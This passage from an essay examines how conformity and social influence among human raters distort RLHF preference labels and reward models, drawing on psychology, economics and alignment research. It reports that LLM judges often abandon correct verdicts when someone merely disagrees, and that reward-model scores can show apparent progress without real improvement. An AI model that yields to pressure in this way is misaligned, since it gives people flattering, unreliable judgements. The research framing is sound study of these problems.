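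Huang and colleagues tracked the effect for the longest time, retesting participants after one day, three days, seven days or three months. Those retested within three days had moved toward the group's ratings, while those retested later showed no sign of a shift. The Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days* reports that the study controlled for regression to the mean. Rongjun Yu co-wrote this study, the one with children, and the critique of the method. A sceptic about the design therefore still found an effect, but much of the evidence on duration comes from him and his collaborators.

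Huang and colleagues interpret the result as a short-term change in private opinion, arguing that mere compliance would not last for days. If they are right, the distinction between compliance and internalisation matters less for repairing data, because a developer who waits a week and asks again in private should recover something close to the earlier judgement in either case. But participants in these experiments saw the group's rating of each item only once. If raters see other people's choices every working day, the influence may be renewed before it fades, and prolonged contact with AI answers could have a different effect.

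Feedback may change what people like even when it doesn't come from other people. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* includes two experiments from 2019, with 88 and 85 participants, in which people learned to judge the attractiveness of photographs. They learned in the same way whether or not the setting was social, and the learning changed their internal standards as well as their answers. Some apparent conformity of taste might therefore be ordinary learning from feedback. If so, showing annotators an automatic quality score could shift their taste much as a group's rating does.

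### From faces and food to text

Participants in these experiments did not judge passages of writing. Franzen and Mader came closest, finding a conformity rate of 38% for political opinions, slightly higher than for lines, but participants were under group pressure and may only have been complying. The planted upvotes on the social news site did influence judgements of text, but all the recorded votes were cast with the score visible, and voters were not asked to judge the same comments again without it.

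The effect may be smaller for text than for faces, because a reader can often point to an error or a missing step, while few people could explain why they rated a face 5 rather than 6. But two competent answers to the same question can be very hard to rank, and Bond and Smith found that Americans conformed more when the wrong line was closer in length to the right one. A shift of 0.3 points on an eight-point scale could easily reverse the ranking of two such answers.

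Ten minutes after the first session of the food experiment, the students also rated 60 new foods for which they had never seen an average. Those who had seen the healthy norm rated the new unhealthy foods 3.88, compared with 4.60 in the control group. They had learned a rule about a whole category and applied it to new foods. If this result holds for text, it would be the most important one for training a reward model.

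An annotator who learned a rule such as "people prefer short answers" might apply it to thousands of new pairs, whether or not they had come to like short answers themselves. To test whether their own preferences had changed, a researcher could mislead one randomly chosen group of raters about which style most people prefer, and tell a control group nothing. A week or more later, someone unconnected with the first session would ask both groups to choose privately between new answers. If the groups still differed, compliance would be an unlikely explanation.

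## How firm are raters' judgements of AI answers, and would a developer notice if they had shifted?

Hired raters usually compare answers on their own and see no running score, so they cannot copy earlier votes as Reddit readers can. They can still learn what other people prefer, because developers often select, coach and dismiss them based partly on how well they agree with colleagues or researchers.

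### Selecting and coaching raters by agreement

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers at OpenAI managed their raters. Each rater got 10–20% of their comparisons from a shared pool, and the researchers showed raters the cases where they had disagreed, to help them improve. Raters discussed hard comparisons in a shared chat room, and some had video calls with the researchers about disagreements. The researchers measured a rater's accuracy by how often the rater chose the summary the researchers preferred, and they dismissed the lowest performers.

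Ouyang and colleagues hired the InstructGPT contractors using a screening test with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers' own labels. Suppose an applicant privately agrees with the researchers on 14 of 20 test pairs, or 70%. The applicant could reach 75% by changing one answer to the one the researchers would probably like.

Other projects used similar checks. *Safe RLHF* (2023) required raters to match 90% of the research team's answer keys, and explained that aiming for complete agreement could import the team's biases. In the OpenAI project behind *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second rater often gave detailed feedback to the first, who could reply.

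*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes it as common practice to give raters incentives to match the labels of researchers and experienced colleagues. OpenAI paid its summary raters by the hour rather than giving them a bonus for each matching label, so their main reason to agree was to keep the work. Bonuses for agreement would reward raters more directly for guessing others' labels, which is the problem that peer prediction tries to avoid.

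Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that whether this pressure is a fault depends on the raters' role. If they apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, it makes sense to hire people who agree with the designers. If they are meant to show what the public thinks, or to decide on its behalf, screening for agreement removes people whose views the developer needed to hear. The screening suited InstructGPT, since OpenAI was aligning it partly to its own researchers' preferences. Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. But Coyne points out that the team also ran a Slack channel for hard cases, which could spread the researchers' views among the raters.

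Published figures give mixed evidence on how much discussion and screening change ratings. The researchers on the summary project agreed with each other on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion may have corrected misreadings as well as produced conformity, and the discussed comparisons may have been unusual. Screening did not make the InstructGPT raters unusually uniform. They agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a separate group that OpenAI hired from the same vendors without a test.

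Developers can check quality without rewarding agreement. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports removing more than 350 raters for failing attention tests or other quality checks, including audits of the reasons they wrote for their choices. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that the developers of major models virtually stopped publishing details of raters' backgrounds and training after 2022, so it is hard to establish how common each approach is today.

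### How often raters repeat their own choices

Pressure to agree should matter most when raters have only a weak view of their own. One way to measure how firm their views are is to show them the same pair of AI answers again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

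Raters who tossed a coin would repeat their choice half the time. A rater who picks their usual favourite with probability 0.8 would repeat their choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The Bradley–Terry model already allows for this inconsistency, provided it is random.

Some judgements of text are much steadier. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of pairs of answers on a five-point scale, then rescored some pairs after a substantial delay with the order reversed. No score changed by more than one point. Judging similarity is more descriptive than judging which answer is better, so it may depend less on personal taste.

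Ghafouri and colleagues found larger swings in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, by comparing the ratings one person gave to the same item or to two items with nearly the same meaning. One PRISM rater scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different words. Among pairs with equivalent meaning, 16.7% had ratings more than 30 points apart.

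These swings did not cancel out. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored requests about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. Demographic and psychological traits only weakly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer could not easily screen them out in advance.

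The scale may explain part of the link between consistency and severity, since a rater who scores most requests near 100 has little room to vary. We also don't know which verdicts were better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters by consistency would improve a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found no benefit from leaving out raters who agreed less with others, but that filter may remove different people, since a rater can be consistent and still disagree with everyone else.

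Moral choices also change over days, even when nobody tells people what others chose. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and details shuffled. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

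Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others kept changing how much weight they gave to each fact. Relying on fewer facts might reflect fatigue or a clearer view of what matters, and the choices alone can't show which. When Keswani and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. For the least stable group, a model trained on one session also tended to get worse at predicting later ones.

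### Would raters notice if someone reversed their choice?

A rater who changes an answer after three days may have forgotten the first one. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters would notice within seconds that their choice had been switched. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from an Anthropic dataset. After some choices, a new page showed the answer they had picked and asked them to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

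Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported. One participant had chosen an answer explaining why people associated the planet Venus with the devil. When shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Thirty-nine of the 50 participants reported none of their four swaps.

The written explanations suggest that participants were truly fooled in fewer than 91% of the swaps. In 21% of the swaps, the explanation drew on the answer shown on the page, so the participant had found reasons for something they had rejected. In 34.5%, it drew on the answer they had really chosen, so they seem to have remembered it at some level. In another 35.5%, the explanation was too vague to classify. Nine people who reported no swaps during the task described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Some participants may have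 noticed a mistake and not bothered to mention it.

The experiment, which secretly swapped participants' choices, shows that people may not defend a choice between two unfamiliar AI answers even moments after making it. It also shows that a plausible written reason is weak evidence that a label records what the rater preferred. A developer who asks raters to review their own labels may therefore miss many errors. The experiment did not test peer influence, because participants learned nothing about what anyone else preferred. It also differed from ordinary rating work, since real rating sites do not secretly reverse people's choices and many raters keep the side-by-side view throughout the task, which the experiment removed.

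Believing that one made a choice can also affect later choices. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people chose between faces, had their choices swapped, and later favoured the face they had first rejected. Wu did not test this for AI answers, since participants never saw the same pairs again.

### How the display and the question change ratings

Raters can change their choices even when their goal stays the same. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a game in which a vehicle loses a point per move, gains one per coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules, so the researchers knew what they were supposed to value. The participants then compared pairs of short paths that did not necessarily reach the destination.

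There are at least two reasonable ways to compare unfinished paths. One is to count the points collected so far. The other is to measure how far each path departs from the best possible play, which favours a path that heads for the destination without collecting any points. One group saw the first number beside each path, another saw the second, and a control group saw neither. Nobody told the participants to use the numbers, but in both groups that saw one, choices moved significantly toward the paths it favoured.

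The change affected the reward functions that the researchers learned from the choices. When the training method assumed the way of comparing paths that the display had encouraged, the learned reward usually led to near-optimal play more often than one learned from the control group's data. Teaching people to calculate one of the numbers also changed their choices, but improved the learned reward for only one of the two methods. Changing only the question had significant effects in some settings.

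Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present these effects as a tool, because ratings that fit a method's assumptions are easier to learn from. But the same sensitivity is a risk when the number shown to raters is unrelated to quality. Their experiment could be adapted to measure how peer influence affects a reward model. One group of raters would judge chatbot answers after seeing other raters' choices instead of path scores, a control group would judge them without seeing those choices, and a separate reward model would be trained on each group's ratings. The game results are no substitute for this test, because the game's participants had an exact rule for what counted as good.

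The wording of a question can lead raters to consider other people's views. Coyne's example is asking whether most people would find an answer offensive, which is a reasonable way to learn about community standards but a poor way to learn what the rater thinks. Raters may also think about the effect of their labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people who believed their answers would train an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm they thought it should follow.

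### Do LLM judges hold their position better?

Replacing human raters with LLM judges avoids the problem of forgetting, because a model can reread its earlier answer. Wu tested fifteen models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 200 pairs of answers. Each model chose an answer and explained why. In one condition, the next message thanked the model for choosing the other answer and asked for more detail. Nine models almost always corrected the message's mistake, going along with it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six went along with it 4% to 33% of the time.

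Some models apparently relied on their written reasons to spot the error. When Wu had the models first state only their choice, without reasons, four of the fifteen accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still corrected nearly every mistake.

Open disagreement had a much stronger effect. When the message correctly stated the model's choice, then added that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider, the median model switched in 91.4% of cases. That figure covers only thirteen models, because a coding error had mixed the two conditions for the other two.

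This is closer to social influence than the swapped choices, since the model receives someone else's opinion. The message gave no reasons, so it is hard to see why it should change nine judgements in ten, even though an opinion can be evidence and some of the pairs were hard to judge. The rate may differ for the stronger models of late 2026, and it does not apply to a judge that rates each pair once and gets no reply. Still, the result suggests keeping other people's verdicts out of an LLM judge's instructions.

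### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu's last experiment measured how much damage wrong labels cause. Wu took 160,800 comparisons from the Anthropic dataset, reversed a random share of the labels, and trained two reward models on the result, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion). Wu then tested both on comparisons whose labels had not been reversed.

The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose. For DeBERTa, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were reversed and by 4.5 points when 30% were. The reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, fell much faster. For DeBERTa, it halved when about 16% of labels were reversed, and for Gemma, when about 33% were.

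The Bradley–Terry formula explains the difference. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A, which gives a score gap of ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85. If 30% of all labels are then reversed at random, the recorded share for A is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, and the gap falls to 0.32. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and that is still A.

A uniformly smaller gap would do little harm on its own, because a developer could lower the penalty weight β to compensate. But with 10% of labels reversed, DeBERTa also ranked about 11% of the test pairs differently from the version trained on the original labels. Accuracy hardly moved because nearly as many pairs went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Some of these changes would probably occur between any two training runs. As more labels were reversed, the scores also depended more on length. Even when half were reversed, which left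 no information in the labels, the model still tended to rank longer answers higher.

Wu also had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers to a question, and judged the picks with the model trained on the original labels. The worse the training labels, the less the picks improved on a random choice. Yet the scores that every reward model gave its own picks rose as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen apparent progress.

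Wu reversed 30% of the labels in two further ways, choosing either the pairs with the largest score gaps or those with the smallest. Reversing the pairs with the smallest gaps did the most damage and nearly eliminated the reward margin in both models, while reversing those with the largest gaps left it largely intact.

Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns much of what it knows from close calls. During training, each comparison changes the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave the answer the rater rejected. If the model gives the chosen answer a 95% chance, the comparison has a weight of 0.05. At 55%, the weight is 0.45, nine times as much. Once a model has learned to recognise obvious winners, most of what it still learns from correct labels comes from close calls, and reversing those labels teaches it the opposite.

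This cannot be the whole explanation, because a reversed label on an obvious pair has a weight of 0.95 and should also do harm. The result would be worth repeating on larger models. Stiennon and colleagues found that labels that raters had little confidence in were less useful than others but still worth including, which provides some support for the value of close calls.

If the result holds, social influence is likely to change the labels that matter most. People in the three-day retest were least consistent about answers they had called only slightly better, and the LLM judges were more likely to accept a false account of their choice when their preference was weak. But these experiments don't show what share of real labels social influence has reversed. The 91% of swaps that passed without comment is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong, and the data that Wu treated as clean already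 contains ordinary inconsistency.

### Why ordinary checks can miss a shared shift

Accuracy gave little warning in Wu's experiment, even though the test labels had not been altered. Developers often get their test labels from the same raters who supplied the training labels. If those raters' judgements have shifted, a reward model can still predict their labels well, as with Reddit votes, and accuracy need not fall at all.

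Agreement between raters can be just as misleading. Suppose 45% of raters privately prefer the longer of two answers, and a shared belief that people like detail raises the share who choose it to 55%. The majority has reversed, but two randomly chosen raters still have a 50.5% chance of agreeing (0.45² + 0.55²). If the belief raises the share to 75%, agreement rises to 62.5%, which looks like an improvement in quality.

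In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) similarly argue that if stress from distressing work changes what many raters reward, checks based on agreement will not remove the change. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but have not measured such a shift.

Discarding disputed pairs does not solve the problem either. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports removing 15% of samples because raters could not reach a consensus. This kind of filter removes many close calls, but if raters have learned to expect the same answer from each other, they may agree on a pair they would otherwise have disputed, and the filter keeps it.

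Statistical tests can do better, but they need either several reward models to compare or a set of labels known to be clean. Wu detected even the 10% corruption by comparing reward models trained with different random starting points. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the possibility of reversed labels into training, with a probability that depends on the pair. This approach should suit errors that cluster in close calls. But if 55% of recorded labels favour one answer, the labels alone cannot show whether 55% of raters privately preferred it or only 45% did and social influence added the rest. The method therefore has to rely on assumptions about which features of a pair make a reversal likely.

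A simpler check is to have raters compare the same kind of pair throughout the project. Stiennon and colleagues worried that their raters' standards might drift, so most batches included comparisons between an early model's summaries and summaries written by people. The share of raters preferring each kind stayed roughly constant. This suggests there were no large changes during the project, but the check could not detect an influence present from the start. Comparisons with the early model's summaries, at least in their more random form, were also the easiest for raters, and a change of standard is least likely to show in easy comparisons.

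Repeating close comparisons would be more sensitive but would need more ratings. To tell a shift from 50% to 55% apart from chance variation, with a margin of two standard errors, a developer needs about 800 independent ratings before the suspected change and 800 after it.

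## What does a reward model learn when ratings depend on what others are thought to prefer?

Economists have a standard model of choices that depend on what other people are expected to choose, and it fits easily into the Bradley–Terry formula. Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions*, took a logistic model of choice, the family to which Bradley–Terry belongs, and added a term for the wish to conform. For a rater comparing answers A and B, the model becomes:

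log-odds of choosing A = h + J(2p − 1)

The log-odds are ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that the rater chooses A. The private gap, h, is the score gap that private judgements alone would produce. The rater expects a share p of the other raters to choose A, so 2p − 1 is 1 if the rater expects them all to choose A, zero for an even split, and −1 if the rater expects them all to choose B. The social weight, J, sets how much that expectation matters, and the product J(2p − 1) is the social term. When J is zero, the formula is ordinary Bradley–Terry.

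A rater who is privately indifferent but expects 75% of the others to choose A will choose A 62% of the time if J is 1, and 82% of the time if J is 3. These values of J are illustrative, as are the shares and gaps calculated from them below. The conformity experiments with lines, faces and food did not measure J for people rating AI answers.

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to many ratings of one pair sets r(A) − r(B) equal to the log-odds of the recorded choices. The learned gap is therefore the private part, h, plus the social part, J(2p − 1). The training record contains neither h nor p, so the fit cannot separate the two. If raters expect other people to like long answers, the reward model learns to give extra points for length, including to new answers that nobody has rated.

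### When raters guess correctly what others will choose

Brock and Durlauf study self-consistent outcomes, in which the share of people expected to choose an option equals the share who choose it. Suppose 55% of raters privately prefer the longer answer about Paris, so the private gap h is 0.2, and J is 1. If everyone expects a 55% share, the social term is 0.1 and the gap rises to 0.3, which corresponds to a share of 57%. If everyone then expects 57%, the gap rises again. Each increase is about half the previous one, so the gap levels off at nearly twice its private value.

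| Social weight J | Share choosing the longer answer | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.39 |
| 3, if raters first expect an even split | 95% | 2.88 |
| 3, if raters first expect a 35% share | 10% | −2.20 |

When J is 1, the reward model ranks the answers correctly but overstates how strongly raters prefer the longer one. If the penalty weight β is 0.1, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of writing the longer answer by about 50, whereas the private gap alone would multiply them by about 7.

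With J at 3, the same tastes can produce opposite results. Raters who first expect an even split choose the longer answer 55% of the time. As they repeatedly learn the actual share and adjust, it rises to 62%, then 72%, then 82%, and settles near 95%. If they first expect a 35% share, it falls to 33%, then 31%, then 28%, and settles near 10%. The dividing line is an initial expected share of about 40%. Volpe (2026), in *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions*, describes such a point as a tipping point between stable outcomes. Raters' expectations would match their choices there too, but any small error in those expectations moves the share away, so a researcher would normally observe only the stable outcomes.

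A second stable outcome can appear only if each addition is larger than the one before. Near an even split, a score gap of 0.2 makes 2p − 1 about 0.1, or half the gap. The social term multiplies that by J, so each addition is about J/2 times the previous one. Below J = 2, the additions shrink toward zero. Above J = 2, they grow until the share is so close to 0% or 100% that it can barely move.

When h is zero, an even split is the only self-consistent outcome until J exceeds 2. Beyond that threshold, the slightest expectation of a majority produces one. At J = 3, 93% of raters end up choosing the same answer even though all of them are privately indifferent, and which answer they choose depends only on what they first expected. Brock and Durlauf show that multiple outcomes appear in their model once social interactions exceed a threshold. The threshold here is 2 because the social term is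 measured in log-odds, and it would differ on another scale.

The more raters privately prefer one answer, the harder it is for the majority to settle on the other. When 55% privately prefer the longer answer, J has to exceed about 2.6 before the majority can settle on the shorter one. With J at 3, the majority can no longer settle on the shorter answer once more than about 60% privately prefer the longer one. If raters' expectations are accurate, social influence of a given strength can therefore reverse only narrow private majorities. This fits the Music Lab result that chance mattered most for songs of middling quality.

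Raters who ignore other people also stabilise the result. If half the raters have J = 0 and half have J = 3, the only self-consistent share is about 65%. This rules out the wrong majority, but the learned gap is still three times the private one.

So far, every rater has responded to everyone else in the same way. Volpe's model lets people conform to some groups and set themselves apart from others. Using data from a Tennessee experiment that randomly assigned pupils to classrooms, Volpe finds that boys and girls conform much more to classmates of their own gender. If raters respond differently to different groups, an even overall split could hide strong social influence. For example, two equally large groups of privately indifferent raters, with a social weight of 1.5 toward their own group and −1.5 toward the other, can settle with 93% of one group choosing A and 93% of the other choosing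 B. The overall split is even, so the reward model learns a gap of zero between A and B, the same as if nobody had influenced anyone.

### When they guess wrongly

An annotator who works alone may never find out what the others chose, so wrong expectations can last a long time. With such expectations, even a weak social term can reverse the majority. With h at 0.2 and J at 1, accurate expectations can only enlarge the majority for the longer answer. But if raters expect just 30% of the others to choose it, the log-odds are 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, and only 45% choose it. The majority reverses whenever the expected share is below 40%.

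People can plausibly misjudge what a group prefers when they see only part of it. *Discrete Choice with Endogenous Peer Selection* (Kashaev and Lazzati, 2026) describes people who attend to only some of their peers, and who may attend more to those who have recently chosen as they did. An annotator who mostly reads messages from a few like-minded colleagues could form a false idea of what most annotators prefer, and different annotators could form different ideas.

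Raters may also follow someone other than the average rater. Tchuente (2026), in *Who Matters to Whom?*, points out that the usual models of peer influence assume people respond to the average of their peers, although some may follow the best or most prominent one. If a developer screens annotators for agreement with its researchers, the obvious person for them to follow is a researcher. In the formula, p would then be the probability that the researcher chooses A. Raters who all follow the researcher do not react to each other, so there is only one outcome no matter how large J is. The learned gap moves toward the researchers' taste rather than an exaggerated version of the raters' own.

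### Why ratings alone cannot reveal the social weight

A developer who records a 60% share for the longer answer can't tell from that figure alone how much of it is social. A private gap of 0.2 would produce this share with J at 1, where raters lean toward what they think others prefer. So would a private gap of 0.39 with J at 0, where raters ignore what others prefer and 60% privately prefer the longer answer. A private gap of 0.59 would also produce it with J at −1, where raters like to be different.

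Collecting more pairs does not remove the ambiguity, because each pair adds one recorded share and one unknown private gap. With 1,000 pairs and a single J for all of them, the developer has 1,000 equations and 1,001 unknowns, even if raters' expectations are accurate.

This is a case of what *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1991) calls the reflection problem. When members of a group behave alike, a researcher may want to know whether the group's average behaviour influences them. But the average is calculated from the members' own behaviour, so the two would move together even if nobody influenced anyone. Members may also behave alike because they share characteristics or circumstances, and raters hired through one vendor and trained on the same examples share both.

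In Manski's example, a researcher knows each student's ability, ethnicity and school achievement. If the researcher assumes that students compare themselves with others of the same ability and ethnicity, the data fit the hypothesis that students match their group's achievement and that ability has no direct effect. If the researcher instead assumes that students compare themselves with everyone of the same ethnicity, and that ability and ethnicity may both directly affect achievement, the same data fit the hypothesis that the group has no effect. Manski proves that a researcher who doesn't already know whom people compare themselves with cannot learn this from their behaviour or tell whether social influence exists.

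Knowing the groups helps only if the characteristics that define them are related to those that directly affect behaviour, and neither set determines the other. In Manski's linear model, if the characteristics that affect behaviour have the same average in every group, then average behaviour is also the same in every group, and the researcher has no differences between groups from which to estimate influence.

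Economists have since found ways around the problem in some settings, but these methods need information that rating data usually lack. Tchuente describes a common method that uses the characteristics of friends' friends, which can change what a person's friends do without affecting the person directly. This requires a map of who influences whom. Volpe compares members of the same group, who share a teacher or other circumstances, to estimate differences in how they respond to their peers. Neither method works with training records that contain only a question, two answers and a label.

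Volpe also warns against using people's actual choices as a substitute for what they expected each other to choose. In a small group, the average choice is a noisy measure of that expectation, and standard estimates that ignore the noise are generally highly biased. A developer could make the same error by treating the recorded votes of five annotators as a measure of what each had thought the others would choose.

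Manski concludes that much of the evidence on social influence must come from experiments and from people's own accounts of why they act. For ratings, an experiment would change what raters expect others to prefer but keep the answers they rate the same, so any change in their choices would reveal J.

### Why knowing the social weight is not enough

Even a researcher who knows J exactly may be unable to tell which option leaves people better off. Bhattacharya, Dupas and Kanaya (2019), in *Demand and Welfare Analysis in Discrete Choice Models with Social Interactions*, show this with data from eleven Kenyan villages, where households could buy a mosquito net at a randomly assigned price.

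A household may be more likely to buy a mosquito net when its neighbours do because it likes to conform, or because it has learned from them that nets are useful. Both can make buying more attractive. The household may also believe that its neighbours' nets drive mosquitoes toward unprotected homes, which makes not buying worse. Sales rise in either case, and we can infer from sales only the difference between the value of buying and the value of not buying.

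Suppose a subsidy raises the share of households with mosquito nets from 30% to 70%, and this increase makes buying a net 0.4 units more attractive relative to not buying. Demand is the same whatever the reason for this effect, but the gains and losses differ. If the effect comes entirely from pleasure in conforming, buyers gain 0.4 units on top of the lower price, and the others lose nothing. If it comes entirely from fear of mosquitoes deflected from other households' nets, buyers gain only the lower price, and households without a net lose 0.4 units.

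Bhattacharya and his co-authors prove that this ambiguity remains even when the researcher knows the exact form of people's preferences and only one self-consistent outcome exists. They can calculate upper and lower bounds on the benefit of a subsidy by assuming that the social effect falls entirely on buying or entirely on not buying. In the Kenyan data, the range for all households combined ran from an overall loss to an overall gain. Narrowing it requires knowing how much each cause contributes, and they suggest asking people about their beliefs to find out.

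The ambiguity about causes also affects reward models. A rater might choose the longer answer about Paris because other raters' choices are evidence that the date 987 is right, or because disagreeing with them feels risky. With the same J, both motives add the same amount to the learned gap, but a user benefits from a correct date and not from the rater's relief at fitting in. A developer who knew J could subtract the whole social term, but that would remove the evidence along with the conformity, and leaving the term in would keep both.

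Bradley–Terry scores have no zero point, which is harmless when the aim is to rank two answers under fixed conditions. Economists usually set the value of not buying to zero for the same reason, but Bhattacharya and colleagues show that this is unsafe when that value depends on what the neighbours do. Similarly, if long answers became customary, their lead over short ones might grow because readers enjoyed them more, or because readers now suspected that short answers were careless. The gap would be the same in both cases, but in the second, readers would be less happy with short answers and no happier with long ones.

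Other parts of the result do not carry over. The theorem concerns the welfare of the people who choose, but answers usually affect users rather than the raters who choose them. For many questions, an answer's value to a user doesn't depend on how many other people receive a similar one, so there is no equivalent of the deflected mosquitoes. The bounds also use prices to express gains and losses in money, and ratings have no prices. The Kenyan study therefore gives a reason to find out why raters follow each other, but not a formula for correcting the scores.

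### Influence as hidden context

A reward model fits its scores to many comparisons at once, so social influence on the ratings of one pair can change how the model ranks another. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give a general account of what happens when ratings depend on information missing from the model's input, which they call hidden context. Hidden context can be the rater's identity, the day of the week, or which of two sets of instructions the rater was following.

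"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that when ratings depend on hidden context, meaning information the reward model doesn't see, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a rater prefers it to another answer, averaged over the other answers. The proof assumes that ratings are unlimited, that every pair of answers is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give any answer any score.

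Suppose raters privately prefer answer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 60% of the time. A's average is 57.5% and B's is 52.5%, so A ranks first. If the comparisons of B with C come from a site that displays earlier votes, and herding raises B's share to 75%, B's average becomes 60% and the reward model ranks B above A. Yet raters still prefer A to B in 55% of direct comparisons, which herding did not affect.

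*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of Borda count, which can reject an option that beats every other option head to head. The survey also repeats a caution about the comparison with voting, which is that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce an enormous range of answers and keeps changing as its developer collects ratings. Real datasets also don't include every pair equally often. If raters had rarely compared B with C, the herding would have mattered less and A would have stayed ahead.

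Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count also gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. A rater who wants A to rank first and expects B to be its main rival can lower B's average by choosing C over B, despite privately preferring B. This social influence is unusual because the rater considers what others prefer in order to vote against it.

Whether ordinary social influence counts as hidden context depends on the reward model's inputs. The influence is hidden context if only some raters saw earlier votes and the training data doesn't record which ones. It is no longer hidden if the developer records what each rater saw and includes that as an input to the model. An expectation such as "people like long answers" is different because an answer's length is already available from its text. The model can learn the effect of that expectation as a fixed bonus for length,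 so no disagreement is left unexplained for lack of information.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model still ranks answers by their average value to raters if the effects of hidden context on different answers are independent and follow the same distribution, and that distribution meets a mild condition. Social influence could meet these conditions if each rater had random, unrelated ideas about what others like, but a shared belief about length does not, because it consistently favours some answers over others.

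Even without social influence, a ranking from comparisons can differ from a ranking by average value. In an example from *Distributional Preference Learning*, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on ratings from students. Most of the students come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information costs 80% of students one unit of value each and gives the other 20% ten units each. Including it produces an average gain of 1.2 units, but 80% of ratings go against it. Comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how strongly, and the paper proves that no method can always recover average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

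Even a developer who corrected for influence by removing the social term perfectly would recover the majority's private preference, which in the Pell Grant example is still the wrong guide to what helps students most.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect hidden context. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one number, and a statistic, r², measures how much of the variation in scores the answers explain. They tested it on the Anthropic dataset, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness ratings and 0.77 for the harmlessness ones, but only 0.53 when the researchers combined them without saying which was which.

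The same test might reveal a mix of influenced and uninfluenced ratings in a dataset, but a low r² would not show that influence was the cause, since honest disagreement also lowers it. If every rater shares the same expectation, the test has no variation to detect. In the example with J at 3, 95% of raters choose the longer answer, which looks like a clear difference in quality.

A cautious scoring rule has the same limitation. When Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer by the bottom of its range of scores, the reward model rated the harmful answer higher for 13% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards, compared with 25% for a standard reward model. The rule helped because raters judging by different standards disagreed about such answers. An answer that everyone chooses because they expect everyone else to choose it has a narrow range, so the rule would not penalise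 it.

### Is it enough to predict ratings?

A developer might reply that none of this matters, because a reward model only has to predict which answer raters will choose, and a good prediction should include how raters respond to each other. A model that forecasts which Reddit comment will get the higher score should indeed keep the social term, because the voters can see the scores too.

The Kenyan study partly supports this reply. Choice data were enough to predict how many households would buy nets under a new subsidy, though not to determine the subsidy's effect on welfare. But the predictions needed an explicit term for social influence. A model without one predicted higher demand than a model with one when few households qualified for the subsidy, and lower demand when many did. A standard reward model has no such term, so its predictions are most reliable when raters' expectations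 don't change.

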